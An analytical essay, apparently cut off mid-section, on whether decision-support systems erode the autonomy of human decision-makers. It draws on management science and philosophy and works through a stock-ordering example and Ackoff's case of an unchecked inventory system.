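# Do decision-support systems erode the autonomy of the human decision-maker?

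## What decision-support systems do, and what autonomy means here

A decision-support system is a computer system that supplies information, analysis or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Doctors use one when they read an automatic warning about a drug interaction, as do bank officers when they check an applicant's credit score on screen and production planners when they compare forecasts before setting next year's output. The person has the final say, but critics doubt that they still exercise the judgement behind it. This doubt is nearly as old as the systems. In 1969 the management scientist Samuel Eilon divided a decision into a series of steps and argued that formal procedures were taking over more and more of them.

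### From management systems to language models

In an early trial in 1966 and 1967, Michael Scott Morton, then working on a doctoral dissertation at Harvard Business School, had marketing and production managers use a computer to coordinate the production of laundry equipment. *Decision Systems Redux*, a history of the field (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019), describes the setup as a 21-inch screen with a light pen, connected by modem to two Univac mainframes.

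Most business computers of the time handled tasks such as payroll and order processing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained that fifteen years of this work had barely changed how managers make decisions. To explain why, they used the economist Herbert Simon's division of problem-solving into intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. A decision is fully structured if a rule exists for all three phases, and a computer can then make it. Where there is no rule, a person has to supply the judgement, including judgement about what the problem is. Most decisions that matter to senior managers are unstructured or only partly structured, and for these Gorry and Scott Morton wanted the computer to offer models and data while the manager did the rest. In February 1971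 they still called such systems "management decision systems". Power and colleagues trace the first use of "decision support system" to Gorry and Scott Morton's article in the *Sloan Management Review* later that year.

The border between structured and unstructured decisions moves. Reordering stock once occupied a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could affect the company's profits. By 1971, Gorry and Scott Morton observed, a formula for the best order quantity did the job better, on average, for standard items. They added that building support for an unstructured decision speeds up this movement, because the builders have to study the decision and look for its rules. They did not think managers had anything to fear, since ten more problems were waiting for every one solved. That may be true of managers' jobs, but a manager who moves on to new problems no longer exercises judgement over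 the old one, such as how much stock to buy.

A decade later, the term had spread and its meaning had become less clear. In *Decision Support Systems*, a 1982 review, Ginzberg and Stohr examined definitions based on a system's components, how often people used it, or how it was built. They thought these definitions no longer focused on the decision, which they considered central. So they returned to the early idea that a system should extend a manager's capabilities without replacing the manager's judgement, and they defined decision support as computer help in situations where automating the entire decision is "not possible or not desirable". As techniques improve, more decisions can be automated, so a definition based only on impossibility would not guarantee the human decision-maker a lasting role. Including "not desirable" allows for reasons to keep a person in charge even when a machine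 could do the whole job.

According to Ginzberg and Stohr, support systems were distinguished in practice largely by voluntary use and control by the user. A user with control can look at intermediate results and redirect the analysis, rather than only start the program and wait. But they also recorded facts that fit poorly with the word "support". Some systems are the only source of the information a job requires, so their use is voluntary only in theory. Building a support system involves normative modelling, which means writing down how someone *should* make the decision, or part of it. When designers build for an organisational role instead of a particular person, the model follows the organisation's idea of proper decision-making, with much less regard for the preferences of whoever holds the post.

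Later techniques changed where the rules come from. Expert systems, the leading approach of the 1980s, applied rules that a human specialist had spelled out. Machine learning derives rules from past records, for instance by finding features that good customers share, and needs far less of the specialist's work. A large language model is a program trained on large quantities of text to produce more of it. A manager can ask one in ordinary words which of three suppliers to choose, and get back a summary of the documents, a list of considerations, a fourth supplier nobody had thought of, and a recommendation with reasons. Gorry and Scott Morton held it essential to model the decision process before designing a system for it, but nobody has modelled this manager's decision process. In 1982 few systems helped with Simon's design phase, the invention of alternatives, because it demanded too much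 knowledge of the subject. Language models now supply dozens of alternatives, though their quality is uneven.

### Four functions and ten levels

"Support" therefore covers very different divisions of labour. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each can be automated to a different degree. A radar display, for example, automates much of the acquisition but none of the selection, while a spreadsheet analyses figures that a person has typed in.

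They measured the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 a shortlist, and at 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then reports to the person always at 7, on request at 8, and only when its program calls for a report at 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. If decision support means a system whose user formally decides, it covers roughly levels 2 to 5.

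A known weakness of the scale is that it implies more automation always means less human control. Many tools automate a task without reducing control. A pocket calculator, for example, automates arithmetic completely, and its owner has as much control over the household budget as before, or more. Automation also alters the work that remains with the person; Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The four functions are more useful here than the ten levels because they show *which* part of a decision has moved from the person to the machine.

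When a bank's lending desk handles an application, a credit bureau acquires the applicant's repayment record, a statistical model analyses it to produce a score, and the bank's cut-off turns the score into "approve" or "decline". The loan officer reads the result and presses the key. The desk is at level 5 because the officer still carries out the decision and can refuse to, but the officer does none of the earlier steps. The cut-off also contains a choice criterion, a rule that says which predicted result counts as best. In this case, someone other than the officer decided how many bad loans the bank will accept in return for how much business.

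None of this proves that the officer has lost anything. She may open the file, ask about the two missed payments, learn that the applicant was in hospital, and approve the loan against the recommendation. This is called an override, and in making it she takes back part of the analysis and all of the selection. The arrangement allows her to contribute nothing but does not force her to. But if she only ever presses the key, her role differs little from the fully automatic loan approval that Power and colleagues list among the common uses of automated decision systems.

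People who work with these tools seem to distinguish between the functions. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 448 software developers, found that they set separate boundaries for letting AI act and letting AI decide. Accountability for a task predicted whether developers would let AI do the work and produce its results, while the task's identity and demands predicted whether they would let AI decide on their behalf. The finding concerns what developers will accept, which may not match what they keep for themselves in practice.

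### Autonomy

Autonomy means self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Stoljar (2024), in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, similarly describes it as acting on one's own motives, reasons or values. Philosophers usually apply the idea to a person's whole life, but it can be narrowed to decisions at work, where a person is autonomous to the extent that she governs her decisions by her own competent judgement and values.

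Competent judgement means that the decision-maker understands the matter well enough to weigh the considerations herself and notice at least some of the ways a recommendation might be wrong. Having values of her own means that she judges outcomes by a standard she accepts and could reject. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) combines the same two elements, rational choice and the goals and beliefs that make up a person's identity, in a definition for engineers. A person can have one without the other. A trainee with firm views about fair lending lacks competence if he cannot tell what a score measures. A gifted analyst who has spent ten years maximising a target without asking whether it is the right one is competent but is acting on someone else's values.

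The requirement about values needs care when applied to employees, who are paid to pursue aims they did not choose. A loan officer can work to the bank's targets autonomously if she is able to ask whether she accepts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Gerald Dworkin came to emphasize this capacity to raise the question, and dropped the explicit demand that a person identify with the desires she acts on. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts accounts on which any value is consistent with autonomy, so long as the person accepts it on her own, with accounts that require a capacity to correct one's values by objective standards. On the stricter accounts, a system that trained a prejudiced official to see what was wrong with his criteria could count as making him more autonomous. The permissive accounts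 suit the present question better because they separate whether a system displaced the official's values from whether those values were worth keeping.

Neither element requires a person to work alone. In the 2025 edition of the encyclopedia's notes, Christman cites "scaffolding", the idea that other people, technology and the built environment enable the capabilities that make up an autonomous life. A navigator with a chart, for example, has more control over the ship's course than one without. Relying on a system is therefore not evidence of lost autonomy by itself. *Self++* (2026), a framework for joint work between people and AI, warns that opaque recommendations can erode the user's *sense* of authorship. But feeling in charge is only weak evidence of autonomy, because people can also feel that they made decisions that a ranking in fact determined.

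Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with autonomy.

- **Formal authority** is the recognised power to make the decision. A minister who signs whatever project her department's software ranks first has complete authority and almost no autonomy in the matter.
- **Discretion** is the range of choices that rules and procedures leave open to an office-holder. A caseworker who may depart from the risk score in any file, but cannot tell when he ought to, has wide discretion that he is in no position to use.
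- **Responsibility** is being answerable for the result. A surgeon may have to answer for an operation that followed a computed plan she had no means of checking.
- **Accuracy** is a matter of whether the decision turns out right. A forecaster who understands a good model, rejects its figure for reasons of her own and misses by a mile has decided autonomously and badly.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also lists among its risks that it may no longer be possible to assign responsibility for a decision clearly to any human. Accuracy matters most for the argument, because buyers of these systems usually pay for it. A system may improve every decision in an office and still leave nobody there governing them. Whether the better decisions justify that loss of control is a separate question from whether the loss has occurred.

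### Whose autonomy, over what, compared with what

The autonomy in question belongs to the decision-maker, the person with formal authority to choose. Others have different interests at stake, including the applicant who is refused a loan and the commissioner, the person or body that orders a system and sets, or could set, its purpose and criteria. A commissioner may gain control that the daily user loses. For example, a bank that fixes one cut-off for all its branches controls lending decisions that it used to leave to local staff.

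Delegating a decision to a machine does not always reduce autonomy. A shop owner who understands a reordering formula and chooses to let it place her orders is exercising her autonomy. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* sensibly recommends that any delegation of decision-making authority be explicit and intended, and in general never secret. The troubling cases are those in which people believe they are still making a decision that the system is in effect making for them. Accepting a single recommendation is very weak evidence of this. A pattern over time may be stronger evidence, whether it is automation bias (following automated advice without weighing contrary evidence, or missing what the system does not flag) or deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill.

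The answer also depends on what the system replaced. Many organisations never relied on a competent person thinking unaided, and using that as the baseline makes nearly any recommendation look like an intrusion. Ginzberg and Stohr argued that top managers are more often "decision ratifiers" than decision-makers. Staff present the alternatives, a recommendation and the reasons for it, and in many cases the manager agrees. For such an executive, the proper comparison is with a human adviser, who also filters and frames, though the executive can usually question an adviser and may know the adviser's biases from long acquaintance. A benefits clerk may previously have followed a rulebook that left no choice, in which case a system that lays out the likely consequences and allows an override could give the clerk more to judge. A system erodes autonomy if the decision now depends less on the person's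 own competent judgement and values than it did, or would have done, under the arrangement the system replaced.

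## Eilon's argument that the system can displace the decision-maker

In *What is a Decision?*, Eilon (1969) described the decision process as a series of steps that starts with the output of information and its analysis and ends in "resolution", the selection of one alternative from several. He also contrasted personalistic and impersonalistic choice. He suggested that management control tends over time to involve more formal procedures, which makes it more impersonalistic.

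In the plain sense of the words, a choice is personalistic if its result depends on who makes it. For example, two purchasing managers may read the same file on a struggling supplier, and one cancels the contract while the other extends it because she has seen that firm recover before. A choice is impersonalistic if a formal procedure settles it the same way whoever applies it. Under a company rule to drop any supplier that delivers late three times in a quarter, both managers would have to drop this one after the third late delivery. One attraction of impersonalistic choice is that such a rule also protects the supplier from a manager with a grudge.

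Eilon's suggestion concerns management control in general, so further premises are needed to conclude that a particular manager no longer makes her own decisions. The argument below is a reconstruction that uses Eilon's steps and his two kinds of choice, but its details should not be attributed to him.

1. A computer system takes over the analysis. Its designers settle which alternatives it compares and which circumstances it treats as relevant.
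2. The system takes over prediction, meaning how likely each circumstance is and what each alternative would lead to.
3. The system takes over the choice criterion, the rule for which predicted result counts as best.
4. Given the alternatives, the predictions and the criterion, one alternative comes out best (ties aside).
5. The person with formal authority can then refuse that alternative or confirm it, but has nothing to contribute to its selection.
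6. Someone who only confirms a selection has not made the decision.

A manager who hands over the analysis still has to predict and judge. If she hands over prediction as well, she still sets the criterion for which results are worth having. The organiser of a village fête who relies on a weather forecast no longer predicts rain herself, but she still decides whether a 40 per cent chance of it is a reason to cancel. If a manager hands over the criterion too, she has given away everything the final choice depends on, so she loses the resolution as well, even if the company reserves it for her in writing.

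Other writers of the period divided the decision-maker into parts in much the same way. Carpenter and Tripp (1972), in *Decision Making Theory and Practice in Command and Control Simulators*, reviewed some 600 books and documents for a US Army training project. One definition they found treats the decision-maker as a system with three components: a prediction system that sets out alternative futures, a value system that handles conflicting purposes, and a criterion that combines the two and selects an action. They classed it as "personalistic", their term for theories that define decision-making from the standpoint of the individual, although the definition doesn't require the three components to be inside a person.

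### A stock order

The claim that one alternative "comes out best" has a standard mathematical form. As Carpenter and Tripp explained, operations research (the use of mathematics to plan an organisation's activities) multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value, adds up the products, and picks the course of action with the highest total. With costs in place of values, the rule is to choose the action *a* that minimises

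Σₛ p(s) × cost(a, s)

Here *s* is a state, one of the ways things might turn out, and p(s) is its probability. The term cost(a, s) is the cost of action *a* if *s* occurs, and Σ adds the products over all states.

Suppose a store manager has to order a perishable product for the coming week. Demand will be 80, 100 or 120 units, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each unsold unit costs the store £4, and each unit it is short costs £6. If she orders 100 units and demand is 80, the 20 left over cost £80, which adds £24 to the expected cost (0.3 × £80). If demand is 100, there is no cost. If demand is 120, the store is 20 units short, which costs £120 and adds £36 (0.3 × £120). The expected cost of ordering 100 units is therefore £60. The table shows the expected costs of ordering 80, 100 and 120 units, first with a shortage cost of £6 per unit and then with one of £20.

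| Order | Expected cost if a missing unit costs £6 | Expected cost if a missing unit costs £20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | £120 | £400 |
| 100 units | £60 | £144 |
| 120 units | £80 | £80 |

At £6 the program orders 100 units, and at £20 it orders 120. The forecast, the alternatives and the cost of leftovers are the same in both columns. The switch comes where ordering 100 and ordering 120 cost the same. An order of 100 costs £24 for expected leftovers plus six times the shortage cost, because the store will be short by six units on average. An order of 120 always costs £80, since it never runs out. The two are equal when the shortage cost is £56 divided by 6, or about £9.33. (There is another switch at about £1.71, below which the program orders 80.)

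The probabilities come from a forecasting model that somebody has fitted to past sales. The list of actions may come from the supplier, who sells in packs of twenty. The £4 is mostly on the invoice. The shortage cost isn't on any invoice, and somebody has to judge how many customers will go elsewhere, whether they will come back, and how much the store ought to mind letting them down. Once the other terms are given, whoever sets the shortage cost determines the order. In a hospital pharmacy, a shortage cost of £6 might cover the courier for an emergency delivery but leave out the effect of the delay on the patient.

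This power is rather coarse, because every figure between £1.71 and £9.33 gives the same order. Suppose head office has entered £6 for a disappointed customer, while the manager would say £9. She sincerely approves the order of 100 units every week, so a log of her approvals would show perfect agreement with the program despite the difference between the two figures. If the probability of high demand then rises from 0.3 to 0.35 and that of middling demand falls by the same amount, the program still orders 100, but it would order 120 if it used the manager's figure. Her criterion was never part of the decision, but its absence affected the order only when the forecast changed. A high rate of agreement with a system is therefore poor evidence of whose values determine its decisions.

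The forecast can also determine the order quantity. At a shortage cost of £6, the program switches to ordering 120 units once the probability of high demand passes 0.4, with the increase again taken from the probability of middling demand. A manager who may edit the shortage cost but not the forecast therefore controls only part of the result.

Minimising the *expected* cost is also a choice. A cautious manager might prefer the order whose worst case is least bad. At a shortage cost of £9, the most she can lose is £180 with an order of 100 and £160 with an order of 120, so she would order 120. An order of 100 still has the lower expected cost, at £78 against £80. She cannot work out mathematically which rule to use. Carpenter and Tripp reported the philosopher Patrick Suppes's argument that no decision criterion satisfies all the axioms that the mathematician John Milnor listed for an acceptable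 principle of choice. Somebody has to choose a rule, and if the manager doesn't know there are others, somebody else has made that choice for her.

### Being bound by one's own rule

Suppose instead that the manager thinks about her customers, sets the shortage cost at £6 herself, and works out the order by hand. Her criterion determines a single order as strictly as the program's did, yet it would be odd to conclude that she is no longer the decision-maker. People with settled values and a clear view of the facts often find only one option they can endorse, and others usually take this as a sign that they have made up their minds.

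I think this objection succeeds against the argument as it stands, because the premise that one alternative comes out best does not distinguish the manager with the envelope from the manager with the program.

 

The argument needs a stronger premise, that the alternative follows from terms the person did not set and cannot assess or change. A manager who uses head office's £6 may still be in charge if she knows what it covers, thinks it about right and can change it in a week when it is wrong. Her choice is impersonalistic, since any of her colleagues would get the same order from the same figures, but she governs it by her own judgement and values. A manager whose screen shows only "Order 100" cannot assess or change the figures behind it.

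Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, listed five assumptions that designers of information systems commonly made and that he thought unjustified in many, if not most, cases. One was that a manager does not have to understand how the system works. In the stock example, if the manager knows that the shortage cost exists, what it includes, and that the order changes at £9.33, she can challenge the value judgement without knowing any statistics. Challenging the forecast takes more understanding, because she would need some idea of which past sales it is based on and what it leaves out.

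Impersonalistic choice and lost autonomy can therefore each occur without the other. A manager who orders 120 units because an angry customer shouted at him last week is making a personalistic choice, since a colleague less affected by the shouting would have ordered 100. But his choice owes little to his competent judgement. If Eilon was right that control grows more impersonalistic, that is a reason to look for lost autonomy in an organisation, though there may be none.

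Following one's own rule still differs in one respect from having a program follow it. Carpenter and Tripp pointed out that theories of maximising treat the value of an outcome as constant over time, whereas Simon described decision-makers who look for a result that is good enough and revise that standard with experience. The manager with the envelope can change her mind about the £6 halfway through the sum. If she typed the figure into a program in January and cannot get back to it, the program will keep ordering by her January figure even after she has met the customers who went without. A criterion she set entirely by herself can therefore come to displace her if she has no way to revise it.

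### Whether the decision has only moved

Perhaps a finance director chose the £6 for every store in the chain, and in doing so decided how much waste the company would accept to avoid empty shelves. On this view, the decision has moved from the store to head office, and it is misleading to say that the system displaced a person, because one person displaced another.

Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has described this structure in general terms. In *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2018), he considers a preparatory decision that creates a situation in which a later decision is unavoidable. The earlier decision is then the original cause of what happens. The person who took the later one may nevertheless be held responsible for it, even if somebody else took the decision that was the "real cause". In the chain of stores, the finance director's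 figure would be the original cause of the 100 units, and the store manager would be the one explaining the empty shelf. (At least one court has reasoned in a similar direction and treated a credit score as the decision itself.)

But Bergstra's definitions also pose a problem for the reconstructed argument. He distinguishes deciding from choosing, and counts a selection from a predetermined menu only as a choice. If the menu of 80, 100 and 120 is fixed in advance, picking from it is not a decision in his sense, whether a person or a program does it. Eilon's resolution, the selection of one available alternative, would often not count as a decision either. In one of Bergstra's shorthand definitions, a decision is an agent's promotion of a proposed outcome to the status of an actual one. He gives the example of a committee that chooses among job candidates and advises a higher body, which then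 takes the decision without choosing further.

By that definition, the store manager who approves the 100 units does make a decision. Her approval turns a proposal into an order that a supplier will act on, although she had no part in choosing the number. This conclusion contradicts the premise that someone who only confirms a selection has not made the decision.

The disagreement is largely about how to define a decision. *The essence of management decision* criticizes the literature for lacking an agreed definition of a management decision, and Bergstra presents his own definition as a construction, without claiming that it describes how people use the word. His approving manager has something close to formal authority, which she can have even if none of her own judgement or values enter into the order. But Bergstra also requires the person who takes a decision to have some grounds for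 expecting its effects to match the intention, and he lists an unjustified expectation among the errors a decision can contain. A manager who approves whatever appears on the screen, with no idea how 100 units will affect her stock, does not meet that requirement either.

The decision may well have moved, but that does not preserve the store manager's autonomy. If her order used to depend on her own view of what customers were worth and now depends on the finance director's, she has lost that part of the decision whether or not anyone else has gained it. The finance director, who commissioned the system, may have gained control over stock in every branch, provided she understood what effect the figure would have.

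When the general policy moves to head office, it can also happen that nobody judges the individual order any more. The finance director set one number for, say, 400 stores and has never looked at this week's order for this store. She does not know that the road outside will be closed on Saturday. The manager does, but the program has no field for it.

In other systems it is hard to find anyone who chose the criterion. The £6 might be a default that the software company put in so that the program would run, and that no customer ever changed. Or developers may infer the figure from past orders. If previous managers usually ordered 120 units when the forecast was the same, their behaviour implies a shortage cost above £9.33, and a program can adopt a figure in that range without anybody having stated one. The inference is unreliable, because those managers may have ordered 120 to get a bulk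 discount. Somebody still decided to install the default or copy past behaviour, but that was a decision about how to build software, and the people who made it may never have considered how much a shortage costs.

### Programmed decisions and the mechanization of judgment

The argument is strongest for decisions like the stock order, which Simon in 1960 called programmed. Mowshowitz (1977), in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, summarised Simon's distinction as a continuum from programmed decisions, which are routine, repetitive and highly structured, to non-programmed decisions, which are unique and ill-defined. For a programmed decision, people can list the alternatives, states and costs in advance, which gives the formula its inputs.

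The first premise is doubtful for non-routine decisions. Rodrigues (1980), in *Processes of Successful Managerial Decision-Making in Organizations*, observed that organisations already have procedures for routine decisions, so little search is necessary. Non-routine decisions begin with a vague understanding of the situation, which becomes clearer only as people work on it. One of her examples is a Brazilian government scheme to reduce oil consumption after a sudden rise in prices. In January 1977 ministers announced that from mid-March drivers would have to buy petrol with vouchers, sold in packs that cost at least 200 cruzeiros, including a surcharge that drivers could reclaim after two years. The government withdrew the scheme four days before it was due to start, because an unexpected increase in exports had offset the cost of the oil. By then it had printed 30 million packs of vouchers,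 at a cost of 10 million cruzeiros.

A formula could have compared vouchers with a simple price rise only after somebody had thought of vouchers, and it could have allowed for the jump in exports only if somebody had listed exports as a relevant circumstance. The ministers would also have had to decide how to weigh the trade balance against public anger and the interests of the car industry. A system might have helped with any of these tasks, but it could not have displaced the ministers as the stock program displaces the manager, because the terms the formula needed did not yet exist.

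This limit shifts as people find rules for decisions that used to require judgement, as Gorry and Scott Morton had noted of stock control. Mowshowitz, then a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, worried that an organisation can also make a decision programmable by redefining it until it fits a procedure. He argued that management theory had modelled decision-making on an idealised picture of science. In this model, noticing a problem corresponds to observation, designing a solution to forming and testing hypotheses, and choosing a course of action to selecting the best-supported hypothesis. But an ideal scientist pursues truth for its own sake, while a manager pursues knowledge to advance the organisation's ends. The analogy therefore leads people to take the goals as given and treat the rest as a technical problem, and independent judgement shrinks as, in his words,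 "analysis of means displaces exploration of ends".

He gave the example of a company considering whether to move its scattered factories into one central plant. The calculation includes the investment in the plant and the costs of distribution, packaging and control. It leaves out much of the harm to everyone else, such as the depletion of energy supplies, the waste, and the greater vulnerability of a society that depends on a few large facilities. In the notation of the stock order, those items are missing from cost(a, s). Even if a manager checks every figure and finds them all correct, the recommendation still depends on a decision about what to count as a cost.

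Mowshowitz thought that efficiency and productivity, defined strictly by an organisation's own costs and benefits, had come to pass for universal values that it was almost heresy to question. If he was right, the reply that "someone chose the criterion" is weaker than it looks. A finance director who enters £6 because that is the lost profit on a unit, and never considers that a shortage could cost anything else, has supplied the criterion without exercising much judgement about it, so the manager may have lost her say without the director exercising it in her place.

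*Making Choices Rational* makes a related criticism of Simon himself. He studied the limits of rational decision-making empirically but, the paper argues, never questioned the premise that decision-making is a rational choice among alternatives, based on processing information. It also argues that such models shaped organisation studies and artificial intelligence together. This premise affects how we judge what a system has replaced. If we describe the store manager's old job as minimising expected cost, the program does the same job with better arithmetic. But she may also have considered whether to stock the product at all, or called a neighbouring store to borrow a case when she ran out. A before-and-after comparison that starts from the formula will miss these parts of her work.

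Mowshowitz's historical case is weaker than his analysis of goals. He described how factory owners broke complex crafts into simple steps that machines could perform, so that unskilled or semi-skilled operators replaced craftsmen. He saw computerised decision-making as the latest stage of the same process, now applied to control. The parallel is suggestive, but it does not establish that managers will be replaced as the craftsmen were. An organisation may want its managers to catch the cases that a procedure gets wrong, and Mowshowitz himself said that high-level managers were in no imminent danger of extinction.

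He also conceded that the technology could in principle support radically different kinds of organisation, as the stock program illustrates. Head office could lock the shortage cost and show the manager a single number. With the same forecast and formula, it could instead let her set the shortage cost and tell her that the order is 100 units for a cost up to £9.33 and 120 above that. She would then have to decide what cost to put on an empty shelf, and she would see the consequences more clearly than she did with an envelope. Mowshowitz thought it wishful thinking to expect computers to support power-sharing as easily as they helped elite managers consolidate power, because information technology extends the tools of bureaucracy, and social and historical conditions limit how people can use it. If he was right, a large chain is more likely to install the locked version, although the program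 doesn't require it.

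## When the commissioner of a system keeps control

Eilon (1971), in *Prescription in Management Decisions*, a chapter of his book *Management Control*, saw problems at both extremes of delegation inside a company. If senior managers delegate nothing, their subordinates have no discretion and cannot develop initiative or skill or share responsibility for what happens, though they may still be useful for watching events and passing on messages. If senior managers delegate everything, authority and responsibility move down with the decisions, and the senior level becomes "insipid", which puts its function and perhaps its existence in question.

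A person who commissions a decision-support system faces the same problem, with a program as the subordinate. The finance director who ordered stock software for 400 stores could settle every order herself, but then the program only does calculations and she has 400 orders a week to think about. If she instead accepts the supplier's forecasts, costs and settings without looking at them, it is hard to say what she contributes to stock control apart from the budget.

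The analogy with human subordinates is imperfect. A junior manager can object to an absurd target and share the blame if it goes wrong, but a program does neither, so the director needs another way to find out that a target is absurd. The store manager sits below the program, and if she may only watch the shelves and confirm the order, she is in the position Eilon described for a level with no delegated authority. A director who delegates everything to the program can leave both herself and the store manager with nothing to decide.

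Eilon's extremes leave open how much the higher level has to keep. Other writers supply the material for a list of five conditions under which a commissioner stays in control:

1. She sets the system's goal and choice criterion, or knowingly accepts them.
2. She understands the system well enough to evaluate it.
3. She learns when it fails.
4. She can change it or overrule it.
5. She has time to do so before the harm occurs.

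### The goal and the criterion

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that people would get exactly what they asked a machine for instead of what they wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

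The factory owner chose the criterion himself, and it was sensible as long as every bottle sold. So a commissioner keeps control only if the criterion she chose also matches what she wants in the circumstances in which the system will operate, including ones she didn't have in mind when she chose it.

A criterion can also suit one department and damage the whole company. Ackoff described a department store that judged its purchasing department on how quickly stock turned over and its merchandising department on gross sales. The merchandising manager asked for the quantity at the optimistic end of the demand forecast, because running out would hurt his figures. The purchasing manager knew this and bought less. The merchandising manager then adjusted his price, and the purchasing manager cut the quantity again. If the two departments had kept each other perfectly informed, the store would have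 ended up buying and selling nothing, and it avoided this only by forbidding them to communicate. Ackoff admitted that the example was a caricature, but its structure is realistic. A board that gave each department excellent software for meeting its own target could still lose control of the store.

Suppose that only this condition is missing. A commissioner understands the program, receives good reports on it, and has the authority and time to change it, but the supplier chose the criterion and she has never thought about it. She will notice and correct the program when it falls short of the supplier's aim, and so use her competence to pursue an aim she might have rejected. This is the easiest of the five gaps to close, because she already has everything she needs to look up the criterion and change it.

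### Understanding enough to evaluate

Ackoff's belief that managers must understand their systems came partly from a case he had worked on. One of the larger divisions of a medium-sized company had installed a computerised system for controlling production and stock, with about $2,000,000 worth of equipment. About a year later, the division sent the company's chairman a request for newer machines at several times the price, with an extensive justification. The chairman admitted that he could not judge it and asked Ackoff for help.

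The system was large but fairly simple. Each part had a maximum stock level and a reorder point, the lower level at which the computer was supposed to order more. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty parts whose stock had been above the new maximum when the division installed the system. He began plotting the first part's stock from old daily reports and found that the computer had reordered the part as soon as its stock came down to the maximum. The system's designer was surprised, and said that by sheer luck Ackoff had hit on one of the few errors the system made. As Ackoff kept plotting, he found that the computer had repeatedly reordered the part too early, so its stock had never fallen much below the maximum. The program was treating the maximum as the reorder point for more than half of the parts on the list.

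Ackoff then asked about parts that are only used together, such as matched nuts and bolts. For more than half of the pairs, the previous day's records showed very different numbers of the two parts withdrawn, and nobody offered an explanation. That day he calculated that the computerised system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. That came to about $1.8 million a year, nearly the price of the equipment. He recommended that the division redesign the system and buy nothing for now.

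This is one consultant's story about an unnamed company, and Ackoff called his own calculations "quick and dirty". But the reordering error does not depend on those calculations. Finding it required knowing what a reorder point is and that bolts leave the store with nuts, but no knowledge of computing. The division's managers knew both facts, and in Ackoff's view they kept quiet because they felt incompetent to question the system. He thought they would never have let a manual system get so far out of their control.

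The managers had most of what the other conditions require. Their aim was reasonable, the daily reports contained evidence of the failure, and they had about a year to act. But they didn't understand the system well enough to question it, so they used neither the evidence nor the time. Ackoff observed that control in such cases passes to the system's designers and operators, who may have many virtues but are seldom competent managers.

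Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help the manager evaluate it. Market researchers at an oil company asked its marketing managers which variables mattered for sales at future service stations. The managers named almost seventy, the researchers added about half that number, and the resulting forecasting equation used about thirty-five. An operations research team then predicted sales better from traffic flow alone, and explained them by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping. A marketing manager can use her own experience of motorists to challenge that explanation, but would find it much harder to challenge an equation with thirty-five variables.

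Programs that learn make this condition harder to meet. Wiener reported that draughts-playing machines could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He expected designers and operators to lose any effective understanding of many of the steps such machines take to reach their conclusions. A commissioner can still evaluate a learning system by comparing its results with something she knows independently, as Ackoff did with the nuts and bolts. This works for stock levels, but less well for a system that ranks job applicants, because she has no independent record of how good the rejected ones would have been.

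She can also hire an evaluator, as the chairman did, but then she has to judge the evaluator. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recounts Millgram's argument that knowledge has split into fields with their own standards of reasoning, so that even an expert in one field cannot tell real experts from fake ones in another. The chairman still had grounds for believing Ackoff over the system's designer, because Ackoff's evidence was a graph of stock levels, which a chairman can read without relying on anybody's credentials. The difficulty is serious when only specialists can understand the evidence.

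### Learning when it fails

Wiener compared a person who controls a machine without adequate information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he gets no signals from them about his body's position, so he cannot stand up. A commissioner who can stop a system at any moment but hears nothing of its failures is in the same condition, because nothing prompts her to use that power.

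Ackoff wanted designers to assume from the start that any system would be deficient "in many and significant ways", and to build in procedures for finding out how. He gave the example of a company that divided its market into about two hundred areas and had a computer model of each. Every month the service marketing manager and his staff entered their tentative policies, the computer forecast the results, and they revised the policies until the forecast matched what they wanted. At the end of the month the computer compared each area's performance with the forecast. If the gap was larger than chance would explain, the company's operations research group looked for the cause and changed the model if the cause was permanent.

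The arrangement makes failures visible without giving the manager too many reports to read. Ackoff had also seen a daily stock report of about six hundred pages circulate among managers. Someone must still decide how large a gap deserves attention. If the threshold let through one chance deviation in twenty, the group would have about ten false alarms to investigate every month.

Some failures also leave no record. When a store orders 100 units and sells out, the manager may never learn how many more customers wanted the product. The manager can, however, count leftover stock. Comparing predicted with actual sales therefore reveals over-ordering more readily than under-ordering. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

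This kind of feedback also doesn't test the criterion. The forecast can be perfect in all two hundred areas while the company pursues a result its managers would reject if they thought about it. To catch that, somebody has to report on things the criterion leaves out, such as customer complaints or the number of staff who resign.

### Changing it or overruling it

In 1970 the management scientist John Little complained that managers practically never used the models his field built for them. According to *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992), he proposed a "decision calculus", a model-based set of procedures for processing data and judgements to help a manager decide. It had to be simple, robust, easy to control, adaptive, complete on important issues, and easy to communicate with.

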